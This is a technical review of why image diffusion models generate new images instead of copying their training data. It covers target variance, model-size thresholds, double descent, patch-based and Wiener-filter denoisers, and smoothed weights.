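Vastola (2025), in *Generalization through variance*, argues that this randomness helps diffusion models generate new examples. The variance of the target is large where a noisy input $y$ could have come from several training examples and small where it clearly came from one. For the training points −1 and +1, the variance is $1 - \tanh^2(y/\sigma^2)$. At $\sigma$ = 0.5, this is 1 halfway between the points and about 0.001 at either of them. A network trained on a finite number of noisy samples therefore makes its largest random errors in the gaps between examples.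 Vastola's calculation shows that, averaged over possible training runs, sampling with such a network resembles sampling with the exact empirical score plus extra noise, and he expects that noise to produce samples in the gaps.

The prediction implies that a model trained on a single example can only copy it, because that example has no competitors. It would also explain why models tend to copy outliers, which have few competitors. In simulations with training points −1, 0 and 1, simple models placed some of their output between the points. With four points at the corners of a square, the models filled in either the sides or a cross, depending on their features and on how the square was rotated.

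The extra noise does not always help, and in the simplest version of the theory it can make the gaps emptier. Its strength is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of noisy samples seen in training, so with a fixed number of features it shrinks toward zero as training continues. Vastola analyses linear models and very wide networks, not realistic architectures.

Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, reply that in high dimensions the target is hardly random. They compared the exact velocity with the target used in training, for 50,000 points on two crescents in the plane and for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The two differed over much of the path from noise to data on the crescents, but on CIFAR-10 they nearly agreed at noise levels below the collapse, which occurs at about 4.

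In Vastola's formula for linear models, the extra noise depends on the target's variance, averaged over noisy training inputs. That variance may be large in the gaps between photographs, but noisy training images almost never fall there when the noise is moderate or low. This weakens his mechanism, because any effect at those noise levels would have to carry over from what the network learned at higher noise.

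Bertrand and colleagues also removed most of the randomness from the training target directly. They replaced the single source image with a weighted average of $M$ training images that always included the source. They used the empirical denoiser's weights, which give this target the same mean as the usual one but less variance. They trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA faces with $M$ = 128, 256 and 1,000. FID never got worse, and it improved slightly as the target became less random.

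If the randomness were the main reason networks generate new images, this change should have led to copying. But FID alone cannot rule out copying. One of Bertrand and colleagues' networks, trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, had a low FID on test images while copying its training set.

Another of their experiments measures novelty directly. They started 256 samples from pure noise, followed the exact velocity for the first part of the path, and then switched to a trained network. They measured each result's distance from its nearest training image, using features from an image-recognition network. When they switched at a noise level of 4, the final images were as novel as those from the network alone. Switching at 1.5 or lower gave results almost identical to the training images that the exact velocity produces.

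The images are therefore new because the network departs from the empirical denoiser between these two levels. In that range, the target on noisy training images is already almost free of randomness, so something other than randomness in the target must cause the departure.

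## How model size decides which denoiser a network approaches

A network too small to store its training images cannot become the empirical denoiser, however long it trains. A larger network can, so there should be a size at which copying begins. Buchanan and colleagues predict this size by comparing two training losses.

### Storing only some of the examples

They use well-separated Gaussian clusters with variance $s^2$ in each of $d$ directions. In high dimension, and as long as the noise does not hide which cluster an example came from, the ideal denoiser's training loss exceeds the smallest possible one by about

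$$\frac{d\, s^2 \sigma^2}{s^2+\sigma^2} .$$

The smallest possible loss is close to zero here, so this is simply the ideal denoiser's own loss within a cluster.

Its competitor stores $M$ of the $n$ training examples and applies the empirical denoiser's formula to those alone. Its excess training loss is about

$$C\Big(1-\frac{M}{n}\Big)\, d\, s^2, \qquad 1 \le C \le 2 .$$

It makes almost no error on the $M$ examples it stores. Given a noisy copy of any other example, it returns stored examples from the same cluster. The squared error is about $2ds^2$ if it returns a single one, and falls towards $ds^2$ if it averages over many. Storing examples therefore gives the lower training loss once $M$ exceeds

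$$M_\star = n\Big(1-\frac{1}{C}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\Big).$$

With 1,000 training examples, $s$ = 1, $\sigma$ = 0.5 and $C$ = 2, the ideal denoiser's loss is 0.2 per coordinate. A denoiser that stores 800 examples has a loss of 2 on each of the other 200, which averages to 0.4 over all 1,000. With 950 stored examples the average is 0.1, and the two denoisers have equal loss at 900. At $\sigma$ = 1 the losses are equal at 750 stored examples, and at $\sigma$ = 0.1 they are equal at 995, because the ideal denoiser's errors are very small when there is little noise.

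A single model handles all noise levels, so predicting whether it copies its training data requires a weighted average over them. Buchanan and colleagues hypothesize that, for some weighting, a trained model copies if and only if its size is above $M_\star$. For any weighting, $M_\star$ is proportional to $n$.

To test this, they trained denoisers in the form of a Gaussian mixture with $M$ adjustable centres and a common variance. They varied the number of examples, the dimension and the number of clusters, and found the smallest $M$ at which at least half of the generated samples were copies by the ratio test, which was close to $0.8n$ throughout. With a single weighting, the formula predicted $M/n$ to within about 0.014 on average, including for held-out combinations. The test loss stayed close to the ideal denoiser's until copying began. They saw an equally abrupt change with artificial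 images made by randomly colouring pictures of clothes.

Buchanan and colleagues chose the weighting to fit the observed transitions, so the number 0.8 is not a prediction. With $s$ = 1 and the weighting they used in training, which favours low noise, the formula would put $M_\star$ above $0.999n$. The theory does correctly predict that the transition is proportional to $n$ and does not depend on the dimension or the number of clusters. The result does not show how many parameters an ordinary network needs per image, because these models have a ready-made slot for each stored example and an ordinary network does not.

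### How large a network each denoiser needs

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, study ordinary ReLU networks instead. They construct one network that approximates the empirical score and another that approximates the true score, both with an error controlled by $\epsilon$. Leaving out some logarithmic factors, the numbers of non-zero parameters are

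$$\text{empirical: } n \ln^4(1/\epsilon), \qquad \text{true: } \epsilon^{-d/2\beta} \ln^9(1/\epsilon),$$

where $\beta$ measures how smooth the true density is. The first number grows with the training set, and the second does not contain $n$ at all. Ye and colleagues conclude that the empirical score requires a network that grows with the sample, while the true score has a compact representation.

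The theorem shows only that both sizes are sufficient, not that a smaller network must fail. It is still very plausible that a network cannot reproduce $n$ unrelated images without storing them, because a fixed number of parameters with limited precision can hold only a finite amount of information.

The word "compact" needs more caution, because the network size guaranteed to be enough for the true score grows exponentially with the data's dimension. With $\beta$ = 2 and $\epsilon$ = 0.01, the factor $\epsilon^{-d/2\beta}$ is $10^{10}$ for 20 dimensions and $10^{1536}$ for 3,072. For any realistic number of photographs, this guaranteed size is far larger than the one for the empirical score. If networks can represent the ideal denoiser for photographs with a modest number of parameters, photographs must have more structure than a smooth density.

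In experiments on mixtures of eight Gaussians in 32 dimensions, larger networks copied more training examples, as expected, and larger training sets reduced copying. Widening the network improved the samples when there were 10,000 training examples, but with only 3,200, wide networks copied and their samples became less probable under the true distribution.

Shrinking a network after training had much less effect. Ye and colleagues trained a transformer on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, removed the 20% of its attention heads that contributed least at low noise, and trained it a little further. The share of copies fell from 73.8% to 68.6%. Removing the same number of heads at random lowered it to 66.9%, so choosing the heads carefully did not reduce copying more, although it gave a better FID (15.1 against 17.1).

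### Why overfitting can be harmless in regression

These results suggest that a network should be large enough to approximate the ideal denoiser but too small to approximate the empirical one. Very large networks have disproved similar advice that statisticians used to give for ordinary regression.

Suppose we fit a curve to 100 noisy measurements. A model with few parameters smooths over the noise. A model with about 100 parameters can pass through every measurement, but usually in only one way, and the curve has to swing wildly between them. The test error peaks at this size, called the interpolation threshold. With many more parameters, there are infinitely many ways to fit the measurements, and gradient descent started from small weights tends to find a fit with small weights, which swings much less. The test error then falls again, often below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues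 described this pattern, called double descent, in 2019. If a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well, the overfitting is called benign.

Very large denoisers need not behave in the same way, even though diffusion training also minimises a squared error. Farghly and colleagues use a linear model to show why. Suppose there are fewer training examples than dimensions, so the examples do not vary at all in some directions. Linear regression on clean inputs gets no information about those directions. Many solutions fit equally well, and the one with the smallest weights gives the unseen directions zero weight. This adds little error if the data rarely vary in those directions or if the correct answer hardly depends on them.

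A denoiser has no such freedom, because the added noise fills every direction. In an unseen direction, everything in the noisy input is noise as far as the training set shows, so the training loss has a unique minimum at which the denoiser removes all of it. If the true variance in that direction is $b$, the ideal denoiser would have kept a fraction $b/(b+\sigma^2)$ of the input. The mistake adds

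$$\frac{b^2}{b+\sigma^2}$$

to the test loss. For $b$ = 1 and $\sigma$ = 0.5, this is 0.8, which raises the loss in that direction from 0.2 to 1. Farghly and colleagues measure the error in the score, where it is larger by a factor of $1/\sigma^4$ and grows without limit as the noise vanishes. In terms of the clean example, the extra loss only approaches $b$. It is small wherever $b$ is far below $\sigma^2$, so in this model overfitting does little harm in directions in which the data barely vary, except at very low noise.

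### Can any network do well on both losses?

A linear model is a special case, and a more flexible network might avoid the conflict. Farghly and colleagues therefore look for limits that hold for every architecture. Call a denoiser's excess loss the amount by which its loss exceeds the smallest possible one on the same kind of data. Their simplest bound, converted to the units used here, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{excess training loss} + \text{excess test loss}\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[L_\sigma^{\text{train}}(D_{\text{ideal}}) - L_\sigma^{\text{train}}(D_{\text{emp}})\big] .$$

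The proof takes a few lines. For any denoiser $D$ and any input,

$$\|D_{\text{emp}} - D_{\text{ideal}}\|^2 \le 2\,\|D_{\text{emp}} - D\|^2 + 2\,\|D - D_{\text{ideal}}\|^2 .$$

Averaging this over noisy training examples and over all possible training sets turns the left side into the difference between the two training losses, and the first term on the right into twice the excess training loss. The second term becomes twice the excess test loss. Test loss is an average over noisy new examples, but across all possible training sets, a training example is also a draw from the true distribution, so the two averages are equal.

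This last step works only if $D$ does not depend on the training set, and a trained network does. At a single noise level, a denoiser that depends on the training data can violate the bound. In the high-dimensional Gaussian example with $\sigma = 0.5$, noisy copies of a training example lie about $0.5\sqrt d$ away from it, while noisy new examples lie about $1.5\sqrt d$ away from every training example. A denoiser could return the training example for any input within $0.6\sqrt d$ of it and the ideal output for all other inputs. Its training loss would be nearly 0 and its test loss 0.2 per coordinate, both as small as possible.

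Farghly and colleagues' main theorem does cover trained networks, because it considers all noise levels above some $\sigma$ together. If a network's excess training loss is small at all of them, a sampler that uses it produces nearly the noisy training set. If its excess test loss is small too, the same sampler produces nearly the noisy true distribution. One sampler has only one output distribution, so the two must be close to each other, which requires training examples almost everywhere that new examples can fall. The proof turns this into a count:

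$$n \;\ge\; \frac{0.195}{q(\sigma)},$$

where $q(\sigma)$ is the probability that two independent examples lie within $8\sqrt d\,\sigma$ of each other. As $\sigma$ falls, this probability shrinks at a rate set by the intrinsic dimension $k$ of the data, and the theorem states the bound as $n \ge (8\sqrt d\,\sigma)^{-k/2}$.

The count in terms of $q$ is the more informative of the two for images. Suppose CIFAR-10 images behave like a normal distribution spread evenly over 20 directions, the rough equivalent suggested by the distances between neighbours. For noise levels down to $\sigma$ = 0.002, the lowest that Karras and colleagues use, the count in terms of $q$ gives a requirement of about $6 \times 10^{28}$ images. The simplified formula gives 3, because its approximation is not yet accurate at that noise level.

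However, the theorem requires both excess losses to be very small. For each one, half the area under its curve over $1/\sigma^2$ must be at most 1/32. For noise levels down to $\sigma$ = 0.1, a network would meet this condition if its squared error for a whole image, whose total variance is 768, exceeded the minimum by no more than about 0.0006. No trained network is likely to come that close to either minimum. The theorem rules out a network that is nearly perfect on both losses, but it allows one that overfits noticeably and still denoises new images well.

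It also doesn't identify the noise levels at which the conflict arises. The spliced denoiser above incurs no extra loss where noisy new examples don't overlap with noisy training examples. This suggests that the conflict comes from higher noise levels, where the two kinds of input overlap and the two exact denoisers still disagree. Dodson and colleagues found that copying arises in such a range.

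### The U-shaped curve

To see how the test loss changes with size, Farghly and colleagues turn to random-feature networks, the two-layer networks with a fixed first layer that Bonnaire and colleagues used to study training time. In the simplest version the features are linear, and there are fewer examples than coordinates. With $p$ features, the network can act only in $p$ directions. For normal data with variance 1 and $\sigma$ = 0.5, there are three possible results in each direction:

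| Direction | What the denoiser does | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the network's reach | Returns the input | 0.25 |
| Within reach, training examples vary | Shrinks the input roughly correctly | Usually 0.20 to 0.25 |
| Within reach, training examples do not vary | Returns the mean | 1 |

While $p$ is below $n$, the training examples vary in every direction the network can reach. Each feature beyond $n$ turns a direction with a loss of 0.25 into one with a loss of 1. If there are ten times as many coordinates as examples, the formulas give an average test loss of 0.25 with very few features, 0.26 at $p = n$, 0.55 at $p = 5n$ and 0.92 once $p$ reaches $d$, after which more features change nothing. In this example, the test loss barely dips before it rises, and it has no second descent.

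In the U-Net experiment, Farghly and colleagues trained networks of seven widths on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for a million steps and kept each network's checkpoint with the lowest training loss. The narrowest networks generated poor images, those of intermediate width generated new images, and the widest reproduced training images. The test loss formed a clearer U-shaped curve in this experiment, with its minimum at intermediate width. They conclude that double descent does not occur in diffusion models.

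### A peak at a much larger size

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, did find a double descent. Their result differs because they drew no new noise during training. They drew $m$ noise patterns for each of the $n$ training images beforehand and used only those $nm$ pairs, so a network could fit its training data exactly, including the noise.

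There are then three losses. The first is the loss on the $nm$ fixed pairs, which the optimiser reduces. The second is the training loss as defined in this report, which uses the same images with fresh noise. The third is the test loss, which uses new images.

Urfin and colleagues use the replica method to derive all three for random features and Gaussian data in the limit of high dimension, and simulations agree with the derivation. At first, the test loss depends only on the number of features $p$ and falls as $p$ grows. It begins to rise at about $p = n$, whatever the value of $m$, and peaks at $p = nm$, where the network first fits every pair. The peak occurs there because the second layer then has as many adjustable weights, $pd$, as the pairs impose conditions, $nmd$. Beyond the peak the test loss falls again, but at low noise it levels off well above its earlier minimum. Urfin and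 colleagues call this malign overfitting.

Urfin and colleagues then trained U-Nets with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on 512 to 8,192 greyscale faces of 32 × 32 pixels, each for two million steps. The test loss had the same shape. Its peak moved to larger networks as $n$ or $m$ grew, and lay roughly where the total number of parameters equals $nmd$, which is about 17 million for 2,048 faces with eight noise patterns each. They do not expect the peak to fall there for every network, because a convolutional network uses the same weights at many places in the image.

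The loss on training images with fresh noise explains why the second descent stops early. This loss keeps falling as the network grows and becomes very small beyond the peak. So among all the ways to fit the fixed pairs, training selects one that also works for new noise, as benign overfitting would predict. But the empirical denoiser minimizes this loss, so the mechanism that makes large regression models accurate makes large denoisers more accurate on training images and less accurate on new ones.

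Urfin and colleagues confirm this by splitting the excess test loss into two parts. The *variance* measures how much the learned denoisers differ from one training set to another, and the *bias* is the squared distance between their average and the ideal denoiser. In regression, both fall beyond the peak. In diffusion models, the variance also falls, but the bias starts to rise before the peak and stays high. The bias comes from a lack of capacity in small networks and from the training objective in large ones, so extra capacity cannot remove it in large networks.

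The exact empirical denoiser can have both a large bias and a large variance. For the high-dimensional Gaussian at $\sigma$ = 0.5, it returns an almost unrelated training example for each new input. These outputs nearly cancel when averaged over training sets, so the bias is the squared length of the ideal output, 0.8 per coordinate. The variance is the squared length of a training example, 1 per coordinate. Together they make up the test-loss gap of 1.8.

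A network can have a small loss on noisy training images without behaving like the empirical denoiser on other inputs, as Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues' kernel model illustrates. A rising test loss also doesn't mean that a network is copying training images. Urfin and colleagues tracked a U-Net with 1.8 million parameters as it trained on 2,048 faces with eight noise patterns each. Its test loss reached a minimum and then rose, but its FID kept improving, and fewer than 0.1% of its outputs were copies at any point.

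### How the two curves fit together

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because the number of noise draws per image decides which curve appears. George, Veiga and Macris (2025), in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, had already solved the random-feature model for one draw per image and for infinitely many. They found that the network changes at $p = n$ from approximating the true score to approximating the empirical one. Extra noise draws help below that size and bring the network closer to the empirical score above it. Urfin and colleagues fill in the cases between one and infinity:

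| Noise draws per image | Position of the peak | Test loss of very large networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p = n$ | Below its earlier minimum |
| $m$, above 1 | $p = nm$ | Above its earlier minimum at low noise |
| Unlimited | No peak | Above its minimum, with no second descent |

With one noise draw per image ($m = 1$), training is ordinary regression, and overfitting is benign. Each image appears as a single noisy point, so the data don't show that all the points around it have the same target. A second draw begins to show this, and Urfin and colleagues already find overfitting harmful at $m = 2$.

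Farghly and colleagues' theory assumes unlimited noise draws, so Urfin and colleagues would also predict the U-shape. The U-Nets that Farghly and colleagues trained came close to this assumption because they received fresh noise at every step. One of their illustrations compares random features in regression, where the second descent appears, with random features in diffusion, where it does not. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the diffusion experiment used 20,000 examples with 10 noise draws each but at most 10,000 features, far fewer than the 200,000 at which a peak would be expected. Marion and Wu drew fresh noise at every step and also saw no peak in the test loss as they enlarged their networks.

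Practical training is close to the unlimited case. Urfin and colleagues estimate that a standard diffusion model for CIFAR-10 sees each image with about 2,000 different noise patterns. If their count for U-Nets carried over, the peak for 50,000 images would be at about 300 billion parameters. The rise before this peak does not depend on $m$. In the random-feature model, it begins at $p = n$, or $nd$ adjustable weights, which would be about 150 million for CIFAR-10. A network for this dataset might well be that large, and would then be on the rising part of the curve if it trained to the end.

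### Large models with regularisation

Few networks train to the end, and many use regularisation, which discourages a close fit to the training data. A common form is the ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. When Urfin and colleagues chose the best penalty for each size of their random-feature model, the peak disappeared, and the test loss fell steadily as the model grew. The best large model had a lower test loss than any smaller model without a penalty.

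Early stopping had the same effect on U-Nets. Urfin and colleagues found that the lowest test loss each network reached during training decreased steadily with its number of parameters, and that a large network stopped early was better than any small network trained to the end. Farghly and colleagues also found that the test loss of their U-Nets no longer grew with width if they stopped training early enough. A large network therefore gets closer to the ideal denoiser during training than a small one does, and stopping at that point keeps it from ending up near the empirical denoiser.

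More noise draws help with early stopping, and fresh noise does harm only if the network trains long enough to make full use of it. For 16,384 faces, FID and the lowest test loss both improved as $m$ increased to about 16 and hardly changed after that.

Farghly and colleagues identify another restraint: almost every diffusion model uses one network for all noise levels. Their linear model is an extreme case, in which the network isn't given the noise level at all. In a direction without training variance, the network's score must then have the same slope at every noise level. That slope is $-1/\bar\sigma^2$, where $\bar\sigma^2$ is an average noise variance, so the network's denoiser returns $(1-\sigma^2/\bar\sigma^2)\,y$, whereas the empirical denoiser returns zero. For $\bar\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, that is $0.75y$, close to the ideal $0.8y$ for data with variance 1. At low noise,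 this has the same effect as a ridge penalty.

They tested the idea on U-Nets that did not receive the noise level as an input. Training on a wider range of noise levels raised the training loss at the lowest level in the range. The test loss at that level first fell and then rose as the range widened, so sharing one network across noise levels helped only up to a point. Practical networks receive the noise level and can adapt to it, so the effect on them is probably weaker.

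The evidence that large regularised networks are best is limited. Urfin and colleagues used a single dataset of small faces, and networks much smaller than the largest in use. The FID of their early-stopped networks also had a bump at intermediate sizes instead of improving steadily with size. They attribute the bump to stopping at the minimum test loss, because FID continued to improve after that point. They expect it to disappear if training stops at the best FID instead, but FID does not penalise copying, so that rule would need a separate check for copies.

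## How locality, smoothness and linearity lead to new images

Trained networks differ from the empirical denoiser in a way that produces plausible new images, and different networks do so in much the same way. Avoiding copying is not enough to produce such images, since a denoiser that always returned the average photograph would also avoid copying. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024) compared U-Nets and transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with the empirical denoiser. On noisy training images, all the networks were close to it at very low and very high noise and far from it between about $\sigma$ = 0.3 and 10. At $\sigma$ = 3, their outputs looked different from the empirical denoiser's but similar to one another. If the networks all differ from the empirical denoiser in the same way, a formula might describe that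 difference.

### A separate empirical denoiser for each patch

The empirical denoiser compares whole images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, instead compute each output pixel from a small patch of the noisy image around it. Let $y_{\Omega_p}$ be the patch around pixel $p$, and $x_{i,\Omega_p}$ the patch at the same place in training image $i$. The output at $p$ is

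$$D(y)_p = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i^{(p)}\, x_{i,p}, \qquad w_i^{(p)} \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|y_{\Omega_p} - x_{i,\Omega_p}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

This is the empirical denoiser's softmax, with distances between patches instead of between images. Each output pixel is a weighted average of the central pixels of the training patches, with its own set of weights. Because the posterior mean minimizes expected squared error, no denoiser that uses only this patch to predict pixel $p$ has a lower training loss there.

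If the patch covers the whole image, the formula reduces to the empirical denoiser. With smaller patches, distant parts of the image can be based on different training images. The output then need not be a weighted average of complete training images, as *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) points out for a closely related formula.

Convolutional networks have a second restriction, called translation equivariance. They apply the same filters everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. The best denoiser with both restrictions compares each patch of the noisy image with training patches from every location. With equivariance alone, the sampler would only return shifted training images. Most networks also pad the image's borders with zeros, which gives the network information about the approximate position of pixels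 near an edge. Kamb and Ganguli account for this by matching border patches only with border patches.

They prove that if sampling converges, each pixel of the generated image equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches the patch around it. The simplest example has two training images, one black and one white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Every generated pixel is then black or white and has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 patch around it. Vertical stripes satisfy this rule if each is at least two pixels wide. About 4.9 million striped patterns satisfy it on a 32 × 32 image whose opposite edges join up, whereas the empirical denoiser would generate only the two training images.

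### Predicting individual images

The theory predicts which image a network will generate from a given sample of noise, so it can be tested image by image. Kamb and Ganguli trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothes, CIFAR-10 and faces. They chose the patch size at each noise level to match the trained network, and found that the patches shrink as the noise falls. They measured agreement with $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than a uniform image. The median was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the dataset.

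The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms. Late in sampling, the patches are less than about five pixels wide. Parts of the image further apart than that develop into limbs independently, with no constraint on the total number.

Faces are an exception to equivariance. For the U-Net trained on faces, the best match came from comparing patches only with training patches at the same location. Eyes and mouths appear in similar places throughout that dataset, and a U-Net's receptive field (the part of the input that can affect one output pixel) covers the whole image, so the network can detect each pixel's position. The other network type, a ResNet, had a receptive field of at most 17 × 17 pixels, and its less orderly faces fitted the equivariant formula better.

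Niedoba and colleagues reached a similar formula by measuring how strongly each output pixel responds to each input pixel. In a CIFAR-10 U-Net, half of the response came from a 3 × 3 patch at $\sigma$ = 0.03 and from a 13 × 13 patch at $\sigma$ = 30. Their own denoiser computes a posterior mean for every overlapping patch and averages the results. One version takes its patch shapes from these measurements.

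They then generated images with several denoisers from the same starting noise and compared them with a network's images, using a similarity score designed to detect copies. Their patch denoiser scored 0.55 on average, and the empirical denoiser scored 0.34. The patch denoiser's images had the same layout and colours as the network's. They also had visible flaws, because small errors at intermediate noise levels grew in later steps.

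### Does locality come from the network or from the data?

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to convolution, which combines neighbouring pixels. But transformers can combine information from anywhere in an image, and those that Niedoba and colleagues examined departed from the empirical denoiser in the same way as U-Nets. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the data are responsible. They compare networks with the best linear denoiser, known as the Wiener filter:

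$$D(y) = \mu + \Sigma\,(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean image and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the pixels. When $\Sigma$ comes from natural photographs, each output pixel depends mainly on nearby input pixels, even though the formula does not require this.

The reason is clearest for Gaussian data whose statistics are the same at every position. The Wiener filter is then also the ideal denoiser. It multiplies each spatial frequency $f$ by

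$$\frac{S(f)}{S(f) + \sigma^2},$$

where $S(f)$ is the power of the data at that frequency. In photographs, power falls steeply as frequency rises, so the filter keeps slow variations and removes fine ones. Strong noise leaves only the slowest variations usable, and estimating them requires a wide area. With weak noise, a pixel and its near neighbours suffice. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) proves a version of this result for Gaussian data with a power-law spectrum. The empirical denoiser, by contrast, uses every pixel to calculate its weights at every noise level. For data like these, a local network is therefore closer to the ideal denoiser than one that looks at the whole image to identify a training example.

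Lukoianov and colleagues also found that changing the training data changes which input pixels a network responds to. On datasets of aligned faces, the inputs that affect one output pixel form a pattern containing parts of a face instead of a compact spot. They then edited a training set so that distant pixels were correlated in the shape of a W, though the edits were invisible to the eye. A network trained on these images became sensitive to inputs in that shape, a pattern that convolution alone could not have produced.

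Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither explanation is sufficient. They trained variants of one U-Net on the same 1,000 faces and generated images from the same noise. The standard version, which halves the resolution three times, generated new faces. A version with four halvings mostly copied its training images, and one with two generated badly distorted faces. A narrower version with the standard receptive field generated blurred faces. All of these networks were trained on the same data, so the data's statistics cannot explain why only one of them copied.

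The two findings are compatible. Lukoianov and colleagues explain which inputs a network uses when it generalises, while Levine and Weiss show that the architecture can determine whether it generalises at all. Levine and Weiss's training set was small enough that a modest increase in receptive field led to copying, so the architecture may matter less with a large dataset.

### When a patch contains too much information

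A denoiser that uses only patches can still copy training images if a patch is enough to identify its source image. Hunt and colleagues calculate when this happens for any denoiser that computes each pixel's posterior mean from limited information about the noisy image.

Let $c$ be the information available to one pixel, such as a noisy patch, and let $I(x; c)$ be the mutual information between it and a clean image from the true distribution. For many training examples and patches with many pixels, under mild conditions on the data, the entropy of the posterior weights is

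$$\max\big(\ln n - I(x; c),\; 0\big).$$

Once this entropy reaches zero, the weights have collapsed onto one training image. The threshold is the same as for whole images, except that it uses the information in a patch instead of the information in the full image.

Hunt and colleagues checked the formula with 5 × 5 patches and between 256 and 16,384 training images. The measured entropies closely followed the prediction for artificial data, where the mutual information has an exact formula. For CIFAR-10 and faces, only an upper bound on the mutual information is available, so agreement there is weaker evidence.

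A larger patch contains more information, and so does a less noisy one. For each noise level, there is consequently a critical patch size above which the denoiser copies, and this size shrinks as the noise falls. We can calculate a lower limit for it by treating all the colour values as independent and normally distributed. Hunt and colleagues prove that the correlations in real images can only make the critical patch larger. For colour images, the limits on the side length are:

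| Noise, relative to the variation in pixels | 50,000 images | 5 billion images |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 21.6 pixels | 31.0 pixels |
| 4 | 10.9 | 15.7 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

At high noise, the side length of the permitted patch is proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{\ln n}$, so multiplying the number of images $n$ by 100,000 makes the patch only about 40% wider.

The critical size is also roughly the best patch size for denoising new images. Below this size, a larger patch helps because it contains more evidence about the central pixel. Above it, the denoiser returns pixels from a single training image, which is usually the wrong one. In one example at $\sigma$ = 1, patches 5 pixels wide gave equally poor results on a training image and a new image. A width of 7 was best for the new image. At a width of 15, the denoiser recovered the training image perfectly but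 did badly on the new one.

### How many images a patch denoiser needs

Keeping patches below the critical size is useful only if they are still large enough to denoise well. Hunt and colleagues estimate the necessary width from the Wiener filter. The power spectrum of natural images falls approximately as $1/k^{2-\epsilon}$, where $k$ is the spatial frequency and $\epsilon$ is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If $\epsilon$ were zero, the images would be scale-invariant, with the same statistics at every magnification. The filter's width is the length at which signal and noise have equal power, and it grows as $\sigma^{2/(2-\epsilon)}$.

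For scale-invariant images, both this width and the critical size grow in proportion to $\sigma$. If a training set is large enough at one noise level, it is then large enough at all of them, whatever the size of the image. For positive $\epsilon$, the necessary width grows slightly faster than the critical size. Setting $\sigma\sqrt{\ln n}$ proportional to $\sigma^{2/(2-\epsilon)}$ gives

$$\ln n \;\propto\; \sigma^{2\epsilon/(2-\epsilon)} \;\propto\; \ell^{\,\epsilon},$$

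where $\ell$ is the largest width the denoiser needs, at most the width of the image. For the empirical denoiser on images with independent pixels, $\ln n$ would have to grow as $\ell^2$.

If 50,000 images were just enough at 32 × 32 pixels, images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels would need about 4.4 million for $\epsilon$ = 0.1 and about 20 trillion for $\epsilon$ = 0.3. The number needed grows far more slowly than for the empirical denoiser, but it depends heavily on the small exponent $\epsilon$, which varies between image collections. In experiments on small images, Hunt and colleagues saw little sign of the necessary width outgrowing the critical size.

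The result covers only correlations between pairs of pixels, which a power spectrum measures. A patch wide enough for the Wiener filter can still be too small to show whether a shirt already has two arms.

### Early training fits the patch formula best

In Kamb and Ganguli's tests, the patch sizes came from the networks that the formula was supposed to predict. Hunt and colleagues removed this dependence by choosing the sizes that gave the lowest loss on held-out images. They trained transformers and U-Nets with attention, layers that can combine information from the whole image, on separate sets of 10,000 images. An epoch is one pass through such a set. The median $r^2$ between prediction and network was:

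| Dataset | Transformer, 30 epochs | Transformer, 400 epochs | U-Net, 30 epochs | U-Net, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 64 × 64 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Clothes | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Digits | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Early in training, the two architectures and the formula generated nearly the same picture from the same noise, even when their training sets shared no images. This is strong evidence that locality does not require a convolutional network.

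With more training, the pictures changed from patchworks into coherent objects. Hunt and colleagues note that this change is easier to see by eye than in $r^2$, which compares images pixel by pixel. The later pictures still depended little on which set of images the network was trained on, so the networks had learned something about images that the patch formula leaves out and were not simply starting to copy their training images.

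### Smoother weights

Another way to alter the empirical denoiser is to keep comparing whole images but make the weights less extreme. Hunt and colleagues list work by Scarvelis and colleagues (2023) and by Chen (2026) among the theories that attribute generalisation to smoothness. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that a neural network cannot easily reproduce the abrupt jumps between training examples, so it learns a smoother function in which several nearby examples share the weight.

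As evidence, they cite experiments in which researchers add noise to two images, mix the noisy versions and denoise the mixture. Networks return an image between the two originals, whereas the empirical denoiser would return one of them. According to Zhou and colleagues, when two close inputs lie on either side of the boundary between two training examples, a smoother denoiser also limits how far one sampling step can drive them apart.

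They propose smoothing the weights deliberately with a temperature $T$ above 1:

$$w_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|y - x_i\|^2}{2T\sigma^2}\Big).$$

For the training points −1 and +1, with $\sigma$ = 0.3 and the input 0.2, the empirical denoiser returns 0.977. Raising the temperature to $T$ = 10 changes the output to 0.219, much closer to the ideal denoiser's 0.183. But at any fixed temperature, the weights collapse onto the nearest training point when the noise becomes low enough, so Zhou and colleagues raise the temperature as the noise falls. If the temperature is too high, the average includes distant images and the sample becomes less realistic.

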